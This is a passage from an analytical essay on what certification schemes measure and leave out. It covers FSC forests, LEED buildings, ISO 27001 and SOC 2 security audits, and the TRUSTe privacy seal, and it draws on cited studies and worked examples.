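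Blackman and colleagues found six other quantitative studies that tried to correct for selection. Only one, in Indonesian Borneo, found that FSC reduced deforestation, and it also found more small gaps opening in the forest. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no effect on forest loss. In the Brazilian Amazon the effects were minor, and the researchers thought this was because the best-run operations were the ones that had applied.

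Auditors' records are another way to gauge how much applicants have to change. When a forest falls short, the certifier issues a corrective action request. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014), in *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, examined 1,162 requests from 35 certified Mexican forests. Most dealt with minor procedures, and they focused more on social, economic and legal matters than on the state of the forest. By contrast, most of the requests in Newsom and Hewitt's 2005 study of 129 forests in 21 countries called for real changes on the ground. The records can't show what managers improved before the first audit, or what they would have done without one.

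FSC prefers a newer study by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, which covers 70 countries from 2000 to 2021. They found that certification helped maintain or increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. But the study compares whole countries, and a government that encourages certification may also be planting trees or policing illegal clearance. National figures for forest cover also usually count plantations as forest. The Mexican study is the better guide to what happens inside a certified forest.

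The strongest recent evidence for FSC concerns animals. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Zwerts and colleagues set camera traps in fourteen logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified. They photographed large mammals more than twice as often in the certified ones, and Utrecht University names gorillas and elephants among the animals that benefited. The study had no counts from before certification, so some of the gap could have existed already. But certification is a plausible cause, because logging roads let hunters in, and certified companies have to close old roads and stop their trucks from carrying bushmeat. A logging company can do both itself, but it has little control over a farmer who wants the land.

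## LEED and the list of green-building credits

A forest company must meet every rule in FSC's standard to get its label, but a building owner seeking LEED certification can choose which points to pursue. LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is the rating system of the US Green Building Council (USGBC), a non-profit. Owners earn points for features such as efficient heating, a site near a bus stop or paint that gives off few fumes. An owner with enough points gets a certificate, whichever features earned them. A harm on LEED's list may therefore go unexamined in a particular building because the owner found other points cheaper.

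### How a building earns its level

*LEED Certification in Building Energy Efficiency* (Ribeiro, Scolaro and Ghisi, 2025) describes LEED's prerequisites and credits. Prerequisites are required and earn no points, and a building that fails one can't be certified. Credits are optional and earn points. The owner usually hires a consultant, who sends USGBC documents for each credit after the design stage and again after construction. USGBC reviews the credits one at a time, and the owner can appeal a refusal or drop the credit.

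A new building can earn up to 110 points. It needs 40 for the basic Certified level, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum. The available points in the table come from *LEED v5 for Building Design and Construction (BD+C)* (2025), a summary of the current version by the Canada Green Building Council (CAGBC). The scores are for an invented office block in a city centre.

| Category | Points available | Points the office earns |
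|---|---|---|
| Planning process | 1 | 1 |
| Location and transport | 15 | 13 |
| The site | 11 | 6 |
| Water | 9 | 7 |
| Energy | 33 | 25 |
| Materials | 18 | 0 |
| Indoor environment | 13 | 0 |
| Project priorities (regional and innovative credits) | 10 | 8 |
| **Total** | **110** | **60** |

The office gets Gold. Its owner earned many of the points by picking a plot near a station, perhaps for other reasons, and by cutting the energy bill. The owner didn't have to test the air before the staff moved in, choose glues and carpets that give off fewer fumes, or buy certified wood. The required items still include a basic standard of ventilation, a smoking ban, and an estimate of the carbon emitted in making the main materials. But the office could have scored as high as 79, the highest possible Gold score, without any points in the two categories where it earned none.

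Strictly speaking, LEED covers only the required items, and applicants choose what else to cover through credits. This avoids the problem River Safe had with its wage rule, because no farm would have left if the scheme owner had added wages as one optional credit among many. USGBC can keep adding credits without losing applicants, but few applicants will pursue a credit that costs more than a point is worth.

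### Just over the line

Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, collected the scores of 5,238 new buildings from an earlier period, when the maximum was 69 points.

| Level and threshold | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Silver (33) | 66 | 494 |
| Gold (39) | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum (52) | 1 | 65 |

To estimate the distribution of scores without thresholds, the researchers dropped the scores nearest each threshold and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. Compared with that curve, the lowest two scores in each level had a surplus of buildings equal to about 19% of the total. The researchers found no jump at 43 points, which is not a threshold.

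The researchers conclude that about one building in five is greener than it would have been without the thresholds. That is true if the owners would otherwise have earned 37 or 38 points and did more to reach 39. But owners who would otherwise have earned 42 could also have stopped at 39 because it was enough, and the counts alone can't distinguish the two cases. In the researchers' own model, an owner who has passed a threshold adds only features that pay for themselves.

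An owner with 38 points, two short of certification, can use any credits to reach the threshold, and some are much easier to earn than others. Montgomery College's presentation *LEEDv5 + Climate Solutions Now* (2025) works through the water credits for a new mathematics and athletics building at Howard Community College in Maryland. Efficient taps and toilets cut indoor water use by 33%. Howard also plans no lawn sprinklers, which the calculation counts as saving 2.6 million gallons a year compared with a hypothetical watered lawn. Total water use falls by 88% on paper, and the current version of LEED awards up to eight points for such a cut.

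*For what it's worth* (Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan, 2018) found that builders who stretch to reach the highest certification levels are more likely to use practices that bring private gains, such as lower energy bills. The label seems to make owners more patient about investments that pay back slowly, which does more to encourage insulation than to protect the forests that supply floorboards.

### Whether certified buildings use less energy

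Energy credits carry the most points, and saving energy also saves the owner money, so LEED should work best there. In 2006 USGBC commissioned the New Buildings Institute to study the energy use of certified buildings, and owners volunteered data for 121 of them. The institute reported that certified buildings used 25–30% less energy than the national average. Critics pointed out that the institute had compared the median certified building with the mean of all commercial buildings, which a few heavy users pull up. It had also excluded 21 buildings that used a lot of energy. Mean energy use across all 121 was higher than the national mean.

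Guy Newsham and two colleagues at Canada's National Research Council then matched 100 of the certified buildings with ordinary ones of similar size, age, use and climate. On average the certified buildings used 18–39% less energy per square foot, but 28–35% of them used more than their match, according to the US Energy Information Administration. ACHR News' *Most LEED-Certified Buildings Save Energy, But Not All* reported that measured energy use was only weakly related to a building's certification level or the number of energy credits it had earned at the design stage.

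The physicist John Scofield (2009) reached a different answer from the same data in *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?*, and he traces most of the disagreement to how the savings are averaged. Suppose a 10,000-square-foot LEED clinic uses 50% less energy than a comparable non-LEED building, and a 200,000-square-foot LEED tower uses 5% more. The average saving is 22.5% if both buildings count equally, but when they are weighted by floor area, the pair uses about 2% more energy because the tower accounts for nearly all of it.

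The pattern was similar for the 35 certified offices in the data. Twelve of them used more energy than their matches, and those twelve contained 68% of the floor space. The table gives energy use in thousands of British thermal units per square foot per year.

| How the average is taken | Certified offices | Matched offices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each building counts equally | 67.8 | 97.0 | 30% less |
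| Each square foot counts equally | 77.1 | 80.7 | 4% less |
| Each square foot, including fuel burned at power stations (32 offices) | 205.0 | 211.9 | 3% less |

The bottom row matters because a power station burns roughly three units of fuel for each unit of electricity it delivers. Neither of the two smaller differences is statistically significant.

Scofield's average is the right one for judging climate impact, since emissions depend on total energy use. But a few large buildings dominate it, so the result is noisy, and a sample this small couldn't rule out a real saving of 10% or more.

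Later figures suggest a modest saving. In ten large American cities in 2016, certified offices used 7% less energy for their size than other offices, counting the fuel burned at power stations, though Silver-certified offices showed no significant saving. GBIG's *Do LEED Buildings Perform?* reports a much larger saving of 26% in Washington, DC, but it doesn't count power-station fuel. It also leaves out of its comparison group any uncertified offices efficient enough for the government's Energy Star label, so part of the gap comes from the choice of comparison group.

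In the most careful test, *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021) followed 60 renovated federal buildings before and after certification and compared them with similar uncertified ones. Certification reduced energy use by an estimated 3%, with a plausible range from a 12% reduction to a 6% increase. Buildings that scored one standard deviation above average on energy points used 12.6% less energy, while higher water scores were associated with worse energy efficiency. The researchers think managers with fixed budgets gave up energy points for water points.

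Presidential orders told federal agencies to put energy use and cost first when they improved their buildings. But a LEED level is based on a total score, so an agency that asks for one hasn't specified which harms it wants to reduce.

### Governments and the people who sell to builders

Government agencies kept asking for LEED certification levels anyway. In 2010 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, announced a $5.55 billion plan for energy-saving work that relied on outside certificates, partly to avoid the cost of developing a federal one. Government bodies owned 36.4% of the projects that Matisoff and colleagues studied, more than private companies did. Maryland requires Silver or better for public buildings of at least 7,500 square feet, such as the one at Howard Community College. According to the American Physical Society's *No Evidence LEED Building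 Certification is saving Primary Energy*, many institutions, particularly governmental ones, have mandated Silver for all their future buildings.

Where LEED is mandatory, the architect of a state college can't abandon it when a new version costs more, so USGBC has some room to tighten its rules. The mandate also makes those rules matter to companies that never apply for a certificate. A credit for avoiding vinyl, for example, could reduce a vinyl manufacturer's sales for every building whose designers want the point. A company that opposes the credit can lobby the agencies and legislators who chose the label instead of persuading thousands of building owners.

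### Indoor air

In May 2010 Environment & Human Health, Inc., a Connecticut non-profit of doctors and public health specialists, published *LEED Certification: Where Energy Efficiency Collides with Human Health*. An airtight building wastes less heat, but it also keeps in whatever its glues, carpets and furniture give off. The report criticized LEED for letting a building reach Platinum without earning any points for indoor environmental quality, according to GOOD's *Is LEED Missing Something?*. It concluded that the names of the levels gave people the false impression that a building was healthy. John Wargo of Yale, one of the report's lead authors, told Scientific American that LEED deserved great credit for its work on energy conservation.

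USGBC accepted that some of the concerns were valid and invited the group to collaborate, but said the report rested on fundamental misunderstandings of how LEED deals with public health (Roberts 2010, *New Report Criticizes LEED on Public Health Issues*). The two sides then met at Yale for an exchange that E Magazine's *The Question of LEED* called blunt but mostly collegial.

Office staff have a more direct interest in indoor air than in farm wages or distant forests, because they breathe it at work. But the developer collects the points, and the staff who move in later can't smell most of the pollutants that matter. If tenants already assume that a Gold building has healthy air, a developer gains little by providing it, much as organic egg producers gain little by giving hens the pasture that shoppers already imagine. The current version still allows the scoring that the report criticized.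 A building can earn up to 97 points, well above the Platinum threshold, without any of the optional points for the indoor environment.

### Chemicals and Green Globes

While writing LEED version 4, USGBC proposed credits that encouraged builders to look into the chemicals in the products they use. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association for chemical makers, wrote to members of Congress that the draft wasn't "science-based" and could make federal buildings less energy-efficient. BuildingGreen's *Chemical Industry Attacks LEED* checked the council's claims.

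The association then helped form the American High-Performance Buildings Coalition. Architect's *American High-Performance Buildings Coalition Calls for Consensus-Based Green-Building Standards* counts 27 member organisations, including the Vinyl Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and a trade group for oil refiners. The coalition wanted green-building standards to be developed through formal consensus procedures like those of the American National Standards Institute, which would have given manufacturers more say. USGBC publicly welcomed the new group, quoting Ronald Reagan's line "trust but verify".

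According to Trellis' *Will plastics industry kill LEED?*, the coalition also lobbied GSA to require Green Globes instead of LEED. Green Globes is a rival rating system owned by the Green Building Initiative, another non-profit. The federal government approved both systems in 2013, but Clay and colleagues found only five federal buildings with Green Globes certificates in a dataset that had 110 with LEED.

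Version 4 kept a credit on the ingredients of building materials, worth two points out of 110. In August 2014, USGBC and the American Chemistry Council announced a joint initiative to bring more technical and scientific analysis into LEED (*USGBC and the American Chemistry Council Work Together*, Walls & Ceilings, 2014). Jerry Yudelson, who ran the Green Building Initiative, said the agreement "validates the science-based position" Green Globes had taken (*Chemical Industry, USGBC Announce Ceasefire*, Architectural Record).

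One result was a 2016 trial credit that Melton (2016), in *Chemical Risk Assessments Come to LEED v4*, calls controversial. The credit considers how much of a dangerous substance installers and building users are likely to take in, rather than whether a material contains the substance at all. Manufacturers have an interest in this approach because a product can contain a dangerous chemical and still pass if little of it escapes. This may be a sensible way to protect office workers, but it does nothing to protect people who live beside the factory that makes the product.

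The industry campaign left chemicals on the list but gave the industry a say in how builders could measure them.

### Wood

For years, only FSC-certified wood earned LEED's certified-wood credit. By 2016, most new-construction projects under the 2009 version of LEED hadn't tried for the point and only 1,677 had earned it, according to Green Building Law Update's *What the LEED Pilot for Wood Is and What It Is Not* (2016).

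The timber industry still fought hard over the credit, which named FSC and excluded the industry's own label, SFI. The exclusion amounted to a public judgement that SFI wasn't good enough. In April 2016 USGBC began a trial of another way to earn a point. Builders had to show that all their wood was legal, that 70% came from responsible sources and that the rest was certified (Reeves, 2016, *LEED moves to accept SFI, ATFS with FSC*). Certificates from SFI and the American Tree Farm System now counted.

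Industry groups declared victory. Sierra Club's *Does the US Green Building Council Consider This Responsible Forest Management?* said the change shocked almost every major environmental group and could be read as either a step towards proving that wood is legal or a "capitulation to Big Timber". Green Building Law Update argued that both sides were exaggerating, because the old credit stayed in place and USGBC hadn't declared any label equivalent to FSC.

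In January 2026, USGBC decided that wood with FSC, SFI or PEFC certificates could all count towards points in LEED version 5. It acknowledged that the schemes differ, but said that all of them offer "solid protection against deforestation", according to Building Design+Construction's *LEED v5 now aligned with sustainable wood certification standards* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the SFI rules of 2016, which had no specific policy on clearing forest for other uses. USGBC also argued that only about 10% of the world's forests are certified, and it wants builders to buy more certified wood of any kind.

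Wood has also lost its separate credit. In version 5 it falls under a five-point credit for building products, which can qualify on merit in any one of five areas: climate, human health, ecosystems, fair treatment of people, or reuse. Builders can earn these points with paints, flooring and furniture, so an owner who pursues the credit still chooses which harms to address.

### What version 5 made compulsory

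USGBC released LEED version 5 in April 2025, after more than 7,000 public comments and a member vote, according to HPAC Engineering's *USGBC Releases LEED v5 for Greater Impact*. The table shows how version 5 treats some of the harms that version 4 left optional or mostly ignored.

| Harm | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dust and fumes during construction | Optional plan, 1 point | Required plan, which also has to protect site workers from extreme heat |
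| Carbon emitted in making materials | Optional, within a broader credit | Required estimate; up to 6 points for reducing it |
| Future carbon from running the building | No separate item | Required 25-year projection and a plan to reduce emissions |
| Effects on neighbours and workers | Optional trial credits | Required assessment |
| Floods, heatwaves and other climate hazards | Optional trial credits | Required assessment of two hazards |
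| Burning gas or oil on site | No separate item | Optional, up to 5 points |

These changes extend LEED's coverage more than anything else in its recent history, and some concern people other than a building's owners and tenants. Tenants rarely pay higher rent because the bricklayers on a project had shade. The assessment of effects on people must consider local housing costs, community safety and protections for workers in the supply chain.

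However, owners can meet most of the new requirements by submitting a document. An owner can report poor worker protections in the supply chain and still receive the certificate, and LEED sets no upper limit on the carbon estimate. The information may still be useful, since a design team that has calculated the carbon in its concrete can more easily order a cleaner mix. Owners must also agree to share measured energy and water data with USGBC every year for five years. If USGBC published the data, it would help settle arguments like the one between Newsham and Scofield.

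LEED limits outcomes mainly at its top level, Platinum. A Platinum building can't burn fuel on site except in emergency systems. It must match all its energy use with renewable energy, cut the carbon in its materials by 20%, and earn at least eight of the ten points for energy efficiency. About one in twenty of the older buildings that Matisoff and colleagues studied reached Platinum.

USGBC describes half of the credits in LEED version 5 as concerning carbon, a quarter quality of life and a quarter nature. The categories overlap considerably. In CAGBC's summary, carbon-related credits are worth 73 of the 110 points, including eight for saving water, which also count towards nature. An owner can therefore earn many carbon-related points without changing the boiler.

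Owners who preferred version 4 had time to register under it. BuildingGreen's *LEED v5 Is Here* gave 30 June 2026 as the target for closing version 4 registration, and projects that registered by then can finish as late as June 2032. For several years, two buildings can both be certified Gold after meeting different requirements.

The building at Howard Community College shows how much the new list may change an ordinary project. Montgomery College's presentation gave the unfinished design 59 points under version 4 and, if the college pursued none of the new credits, 51 under version 5. The building would still get Silver, which is all that Maryland requires.

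## ISO 27001 and the scope the applicant writes

A company that wants ISO 27001 certification decides which part of its business the certificate applies to and how much risk is acceptable there. This gives it even more freedom than a building owner has under LEED, where the owner picks points from a list that USGBC wrote.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for protecting information. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write and sell it, and independent certifiers audit companies against it.

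### What the auditor checks

The certificate applies to a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to protect information. An auditor checks whether the company assesses its risks, puts people in charge of them and corrects what goes wrong, but doesn't have to try to break in. ISO (2022) describes the current edition as a way to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements".

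A certified company's product may still be easy to attack. In *Rules on claims you can make regarding certification*, the British certifier Amtivo tells its clients not to use the certification mark on packaging in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

### From the scope statement to the statement of applicability

The company first writes down its scope. According to ISO (2024), which sets the rules for certifiers, a management system can cover a whole organisation or only particular sections or functions. When setting the scope, the company has to consider its legal and contractual obligations and how the work inside the boundary depends on work that others do.

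The company next assesses its risks. It lists the ways in which information within the scope could leak, become corrupted or be unavailable when needed. It estimates how likely each event is and how bad the consequences would be, and names an owner for each risk. Then it compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk, which it also sets.

The company chooses security measures, known as controls, for the risks it wants to reduce. To catch omissions, it must compare its choices with Annex A, a list of 93 controls that range from background checks on staff to the protection of cables. It doesn't have to adopt every control on the list.

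The company writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs, why it needs them and whether it has put them in place. It must also justify leaving out any Annex A control. The risk owners then approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

Under the standard, a company can't skip any part of this procedure. Auditors also have to consider the system's boundary and how the risk decisions relate to the statement of applicability, according to CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*. An auditor can therefore challenge a careless exclusion, but whether an exclusion is careless depends on the scope.

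### One data centre and two services

Suppose a company called Larkhill rents out servers in a data centre in Leeds. It also sells a payroll app, which developers in another office write and run on a different company's cloud. Larkhill certifies only the data centre. Its statement of applicability leaves out the controls on secure programming because nobody at the data centre writes software, and the auditor rightly accepts this.

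Larkhill's sales team then offers the payroll app to a hospital and puts "ISO 27001 certified" on the proposal. The hospital would store its employees' salaries and bank details in an app that no auditor has looked at. The programming controls that made no sense for the data centre are among the ones the hospital needs most.

Larkhill's certifier could object to the proposal, because certifiers such as Amtivo forbid clients to mislead people about the scope of their certification. A proposal that mentioned the data centre in small print would be harder to fault, but the hospital might still misunderstand it.

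A careful buyer can find out. The British accreditation body UKAS (2022) makes certifiers upload client details to a public register and update them at least every four weeks. Certifiers can hide the details only for reasons such as national security or a serious safety risk. The hospital can also ask Larkhill for its statement of applicability, although ISO 27001 doesn't oblige Larkhill to share it.

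The hospital's purchasing department has a reason to do this work, because a breach would cause it trouble. It could refuse to buy until Larkhill brings the app within the scope. The employees whose bank details are at risk usually have no part in the negotiation.

### Whose losses count

ISO's rules for certifiers link information security risk to threats that could "cause harm to an organization". ISO (2022) acknowledges in ISO/IEC 27557, its guidance on privacy risk, that security assessments have "traditionally focused on risk to an organization", while privacy assessments have mainly covered effects on individuals.

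The difference can change which controls a company buys. Suppose Larkhill extends its certificate to the payroll app, which holds the bank details of 40,000 people. A breach has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost Larkhill £500,000 in legal fees and lost clients, so its expected loss is £10,000 a year. Stronger protection would remove the risk but cost £30,000 a year, so Larkhill accepts the risk.

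The breach would also cost each of the 40,000 people £50 in money and trouble, or £2 million altogether. That adds £40,000 a year to the expected loss, which makes the protection worth buying. But Larkhill can document its decision, get the risk owner's approval and keep its certificate.

ISO 27001 allows Larkhill to count those people's losses. Larkhill has to identify the "interested parties" relevant to its security and decide which of their requirements to address, and it could include those people. Clients and the law can also make Larkhill bear those losses. An employer may demand compensation for its staff in the contract, and Annex A has a control on meeting privacy law. If damages and fines raised Larkhill's cost from a breach above £1.5 million, it would buy the protection out of self-interest.

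This works less well for people whom no client represents. A data broker may sell profiles of people who have never heard of it. Its clients want accurate profiles and a reliable service, and they may not care much if a thief gets a copy. The people profiled are outsiders in the same sense as people who live downstream of an orchard.

### The privacy extension

ISO/IEC 27701 is ISO's standard for managing personal data. It began in 2019 as an extension of ISO 27001, and companies had to hold an ISO 27001 certificate before they could be certified to it. Smyle's *ISO 27701 Becomes a Standalone Standard* reports that the edition published in October 2025 removed that condition. Smyle works for BBB National Programs, which promotes other privacy certifications.

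The extension requires a company to include the people whose data it processes among its interested parties (ISO, 2025). The risk assessment must cover the consequences for them as well as for the company, so Larkhill could no longer ignore the £2 million.

Larkhill would still set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It could record that a breach would hurt 40,000 people, judge a 2% chance acceptable and do nothing more. It could also leave out privacy controls that its risk assessment found unnecessary. A European refinement of the standard doesn't let companies exclude privacy controls that fall within their scope, according to iTeh's *Privacy Information Management System per ISO/IEC 27701*.

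ISO/IEC 27701 no longer requires an ISO 27001 certificate, which makes it cheaper for companies that only want to show how they handle personal data. They still need a security programme, but ISO only recommends the topics the programme should address, such as access control and cryptography. ISO's AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also has the applicant set the scope and assess the risks.

### SOC 2 and its optional categories

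American business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls and gives an opinion on them, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

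SOC 2 leaves less to the applicant than the older SAS 70 reports did. Under SAS 70, service providers could choose which controls to include, as Zeltser describes, and many still advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified." SOC 2 sets criteria in five categories, but the company chooses which categories its report covers. The accounting firm KPMG advises companies to base that choice on their commitments to clients.

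Security is compulsory in practice, although AICPA guidance from 2020 doesn't strictly require it. CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* (2024) found the category in all 73 SOC 2 reports it examined. The table shows how often companies chose the other categories. The 2023 figures for processing integrity and privacy come from Pivot Point Security.

| Category | What it concerns | Reports in 2023 | Reports in 2024 |
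|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access | 100% | 100% |
| Availability | Whether the service is running when clients need it | 71% | 75% |
| Confidentiality | Information the company has promised to protect | 34% | 64% |
| Processing integrity | Whether the system processes data completely and correctly | 16% | 14% |
| Privacy | How the company collects, uses and discloses personal information | 5% | 7% |

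Availability matters directly to clients, and 55 of the 73 companies had it checked. Only five chose privacy, the category that would most help the people listed in Larkhill's payroll files.

Weak demand may not be the whole explanation. Adding privacy means meeting 18 more criteria, compared with two for confidentiality, and CBIZ considers this a significant deterrent. Some companies also store data for clients and never deal with the people it describes, so duties such as asking for consent fall mainly on the client. The figures don't show how much each cause matters. Companies do seem willing to add a category that takes little work and is useful to clients, as many did with confidentiality, though some of the increase in confidentiality may reflect a change in the sample, which nearly doubled from 38 reports.

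Companies also leave their suppliers out of scope. CBIZ examined 193 reports, including 120 SOC 1 reports, which cover controls over financial reporting. About 90% of the companies relied on other service providers, and 96% of those companies excluded all their providers from the audit. CBIZ considers this sensible, since Amazon can't take part in every client's audit. A hospital would then need a separate report on the cloud that runs its payroll app.

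Coverage doesn't seem to change quickly either. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) analysed more than 400 assurance reports that its British firm issued between 2021 and 2023, about half of them on financial controls. The number of controls hardly changed, and KPMG thought companies hadn't done enough to update them for newer threats and the spread of AI.

### Why companies apply and what follows

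CBIZ found that companies most often sought a SOC report because a customer or vendor asked for one. KPMG issued over 80% more reports in 2023 than in 2021, and attributes the increase to regulation, a better understanding of supply-chain risk and companies' wish for a competitive edge. Both firms sell these audits, and neither sample is random or includes ISO 27001 certificates. Still, their explanations fit the way companies choose categories.

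Buyers also save work by accepting a report. A study cited by CBIZ found that 84% of companies send their suppliers security questionnaires, some with more than 2,500 questions, but only 34% of the professionals who manage supplier risks find them useful.

None of this shows that certification increases sales or prevents breaches. The number of reports could be growing because they work, or only because customers keep asking for them. A good test for breaches would follow similar companies before and after certification, as Blackman and colleagues did with Mexican forests. It would also have to account for the chance that certified companies find more breaches because they look harder.

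Some evidence on sales comes from the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, cites a study of price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. He himself studied whether the websites with seals deserved visitors' trust.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Its founders wanted to show that companies could protect privacy without new regulation. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive rules.

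Edelman reasoned that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. To test this, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software gave each website's sign-up form a separate email address and counted the messages each address received. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

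| Sites | Number tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

In *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant after he accounted for a site's popularity and type of address, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He also found evidence that search advertisements led to less safe sites than ordinary search results did.

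Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the applicants least worthy of certification. A dubious site has a lot to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. In forest certification, by contrast, well-run forests were more likely to apply, probably because they needed fewer changes.

TRUSTe's rules also dealt with what a website disclosed about its use of personal information, and didn't restrict software downloads or the amount of email a site sent. When testers gave one address to MaxMoolah, a certified site, they received 485 emails a week. A site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking a TRUSTe rule, so part of the result reflects the difference between what visitors expected the seal to cover and what it covered.

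In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name was on its list only because of a database error. Such errors would have to be common to overturn the result, since removing ten of the 50 untrustworthy sites would still leave a rate of 4.4%.

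TRUSTe agreed that its website rules did not cover software problems and said it was about to launch a separate programme for downloads. According to Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*, RealNetworks, Microsoft and Apple had already kept their seals after privacy controversies because TRUSTe treated software as outside its programme.

BBBOnLine had no rules on downloads or email volume either, but it required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than other sites, although there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine later closed the privacy seal to new applicants, seemingly because so few sites had joined. TRUSTe, by comparison, had 1,554 members in January 2006.

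TRUSTe's membership seems to have become worse as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no test results from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. It alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised between 2006 and January 2013, and had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The charges concerned broken promises, and the FTC did not accuse TRUSTe of covering too little.

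### The case for letting applicants choose

There are good reasons for standards to be flexible. A two-person design studio run from home has no server room, so requiring locks for one would add cost without protecting anybody. If ISO 27001 required all 93 controls, many small companies would not find certification worthwhile and might never assess their risks. A hospital and a bakery also face different threats, and a single list for both would probably be too long for the bakery and too weak for the hospital.

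More controls don't necessarily mean more security. CBIZ thinks most of its clients can cover security adequately with 50 to 60 controls. The share of SOC 2 reports with 150 or more security controls rose from 16% to 23% in a year, and CBIZ suspects that generic software checklists are inflating the counts.

Companies that start with a narrow report may also broaden it later. Lazarus Alliance's *2026 SOC 2 Audit Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 75 examinations the audit firm completed between January 2025 and June 2026. Most first-time reports covered only security, while renewals were more likely to cover three or more categories. The firm advises newcomers to do a security-only report properly before attempting more. The figures don't prove that companies broaden their reports over time, because larger companies may be more likely to renew.

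This defence is stronger for letting a company choose its controls than for letting it choose whose losses to count. The studio can skip the server-room rule because it has no server room, but Larkhill's 40,000 people exist whether or not its risk assessment includes them. ISO/IEC 27701 requires a company to consider people like them and still lets it choose controls that suit its size. ISO could add the same requirement to ISO 27001 without imposing a fixed list of controls, though some companies would face a longer assessment that their customers hadn't asked for.

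## What the five schemes share, where they differ, and whether customers explain it

In all five schemes, the applicant usually pays for the certificate, and the certified activity can still harm people in ways that auditors are not required to check.

| Scheme | Who pays | Harm it put first | What it left out | Who can change the list | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US organic | Farms and food companies | Synthetic pesticides and other inputs | Farmworkers' pay and conditions | Congress and USDA | Looser on synthetic ingredients, stricter on grazing and hens |
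| Fairtrade | Growers' groups and traders | Low prices paid to small farmers | Pickers on small farms | Member organisations, with growers holding half the votes by 2014 | Easier for big brands, later stricter for employers |
| FSC | Forest managers and wood companies | Destructive logging | Forests whose owners clear them and never apply | Members, voting in three chambers | Stricter written rules in the US, more flexible on plantations and intact forest |
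| LEED | Building owners | Energy use | Indoor air and materials, if the owner skips those points | USGBC and its members | A longer compulsory list, mostly of plans and assessments |
| ISO 27001 | Companies that sell to other businesses | Threats to the company's own information | Losses to the people whose data it holds | ISO and IEC, though the applicant sets the scope | Privacy went into a separate standard |

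The gaps have different causes. The organic standard has no rule on wages, LEED lets building owners skip indoor air, and FSC's rules don't cover forest owners who never apply. A new rule could therefore help organic farmworkers, but FSC's members could not close their gap by adding rules.

The orchard example suggests that schemes check the harms paying customers want checked, which would explain most of the table. The SOC 2 figures fit this explanation best, since companies were far more likely to have auditors check availability, which matters to their clients, than privacy. But four other explanations predict many of the same gaps.

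### Founders, law, lobbying and ease of measurement

Fair Trade is the strongest evidence that founders, rather than customers, decide which harms get measured. Its founders pictured a family farm that hired nobody, and that picture shaped the standard for years. Rival Fair Trade labels in the United States competed for the same shoppers but had very different rules on hired workers. If shoppers decided coverage, those rules should have been more alike. This comparison isn't conclusive, because labels can specialise in different kinds of shopper. A better test would be a scheme whose leaders changed while its buyers stayed the same. Fair Trade USA's departure from Fairtrade International in 2011 comes close, but its new rules also suited companies that wanted to buy from estates.

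Law explains the organic rules on hens better than customers do. The rule on outdoor access came and went with changes of government, and shoppers' opinions didn't swing the same way. For farmworkers, both the law and weak demand worked against a wage rule, so the American case can't show which mattered more. Organic standards in countries that let certifiers add their own requirements might show this. If certifiers there have added wage rules without losing many farms, the American law is probably the main obstacle.

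The lobbying explanation fits LEED. Chemical makers don't apply for LEED certificates, so their influence over how builders assess chemicals can't count as pressure from applicants. The same goes for the timber trade's campaign, since most builders ignored the certified-wood point. The 2005 fight over synthetic ingredients in organic food is harder to classify, because the companies that lobbied Congress also sold food under the label. Evidence about who asked for each change would help. For example, someone could sort the 7,000 public comments on LEED version 5 by sender and check whose requests USGBC accepted.

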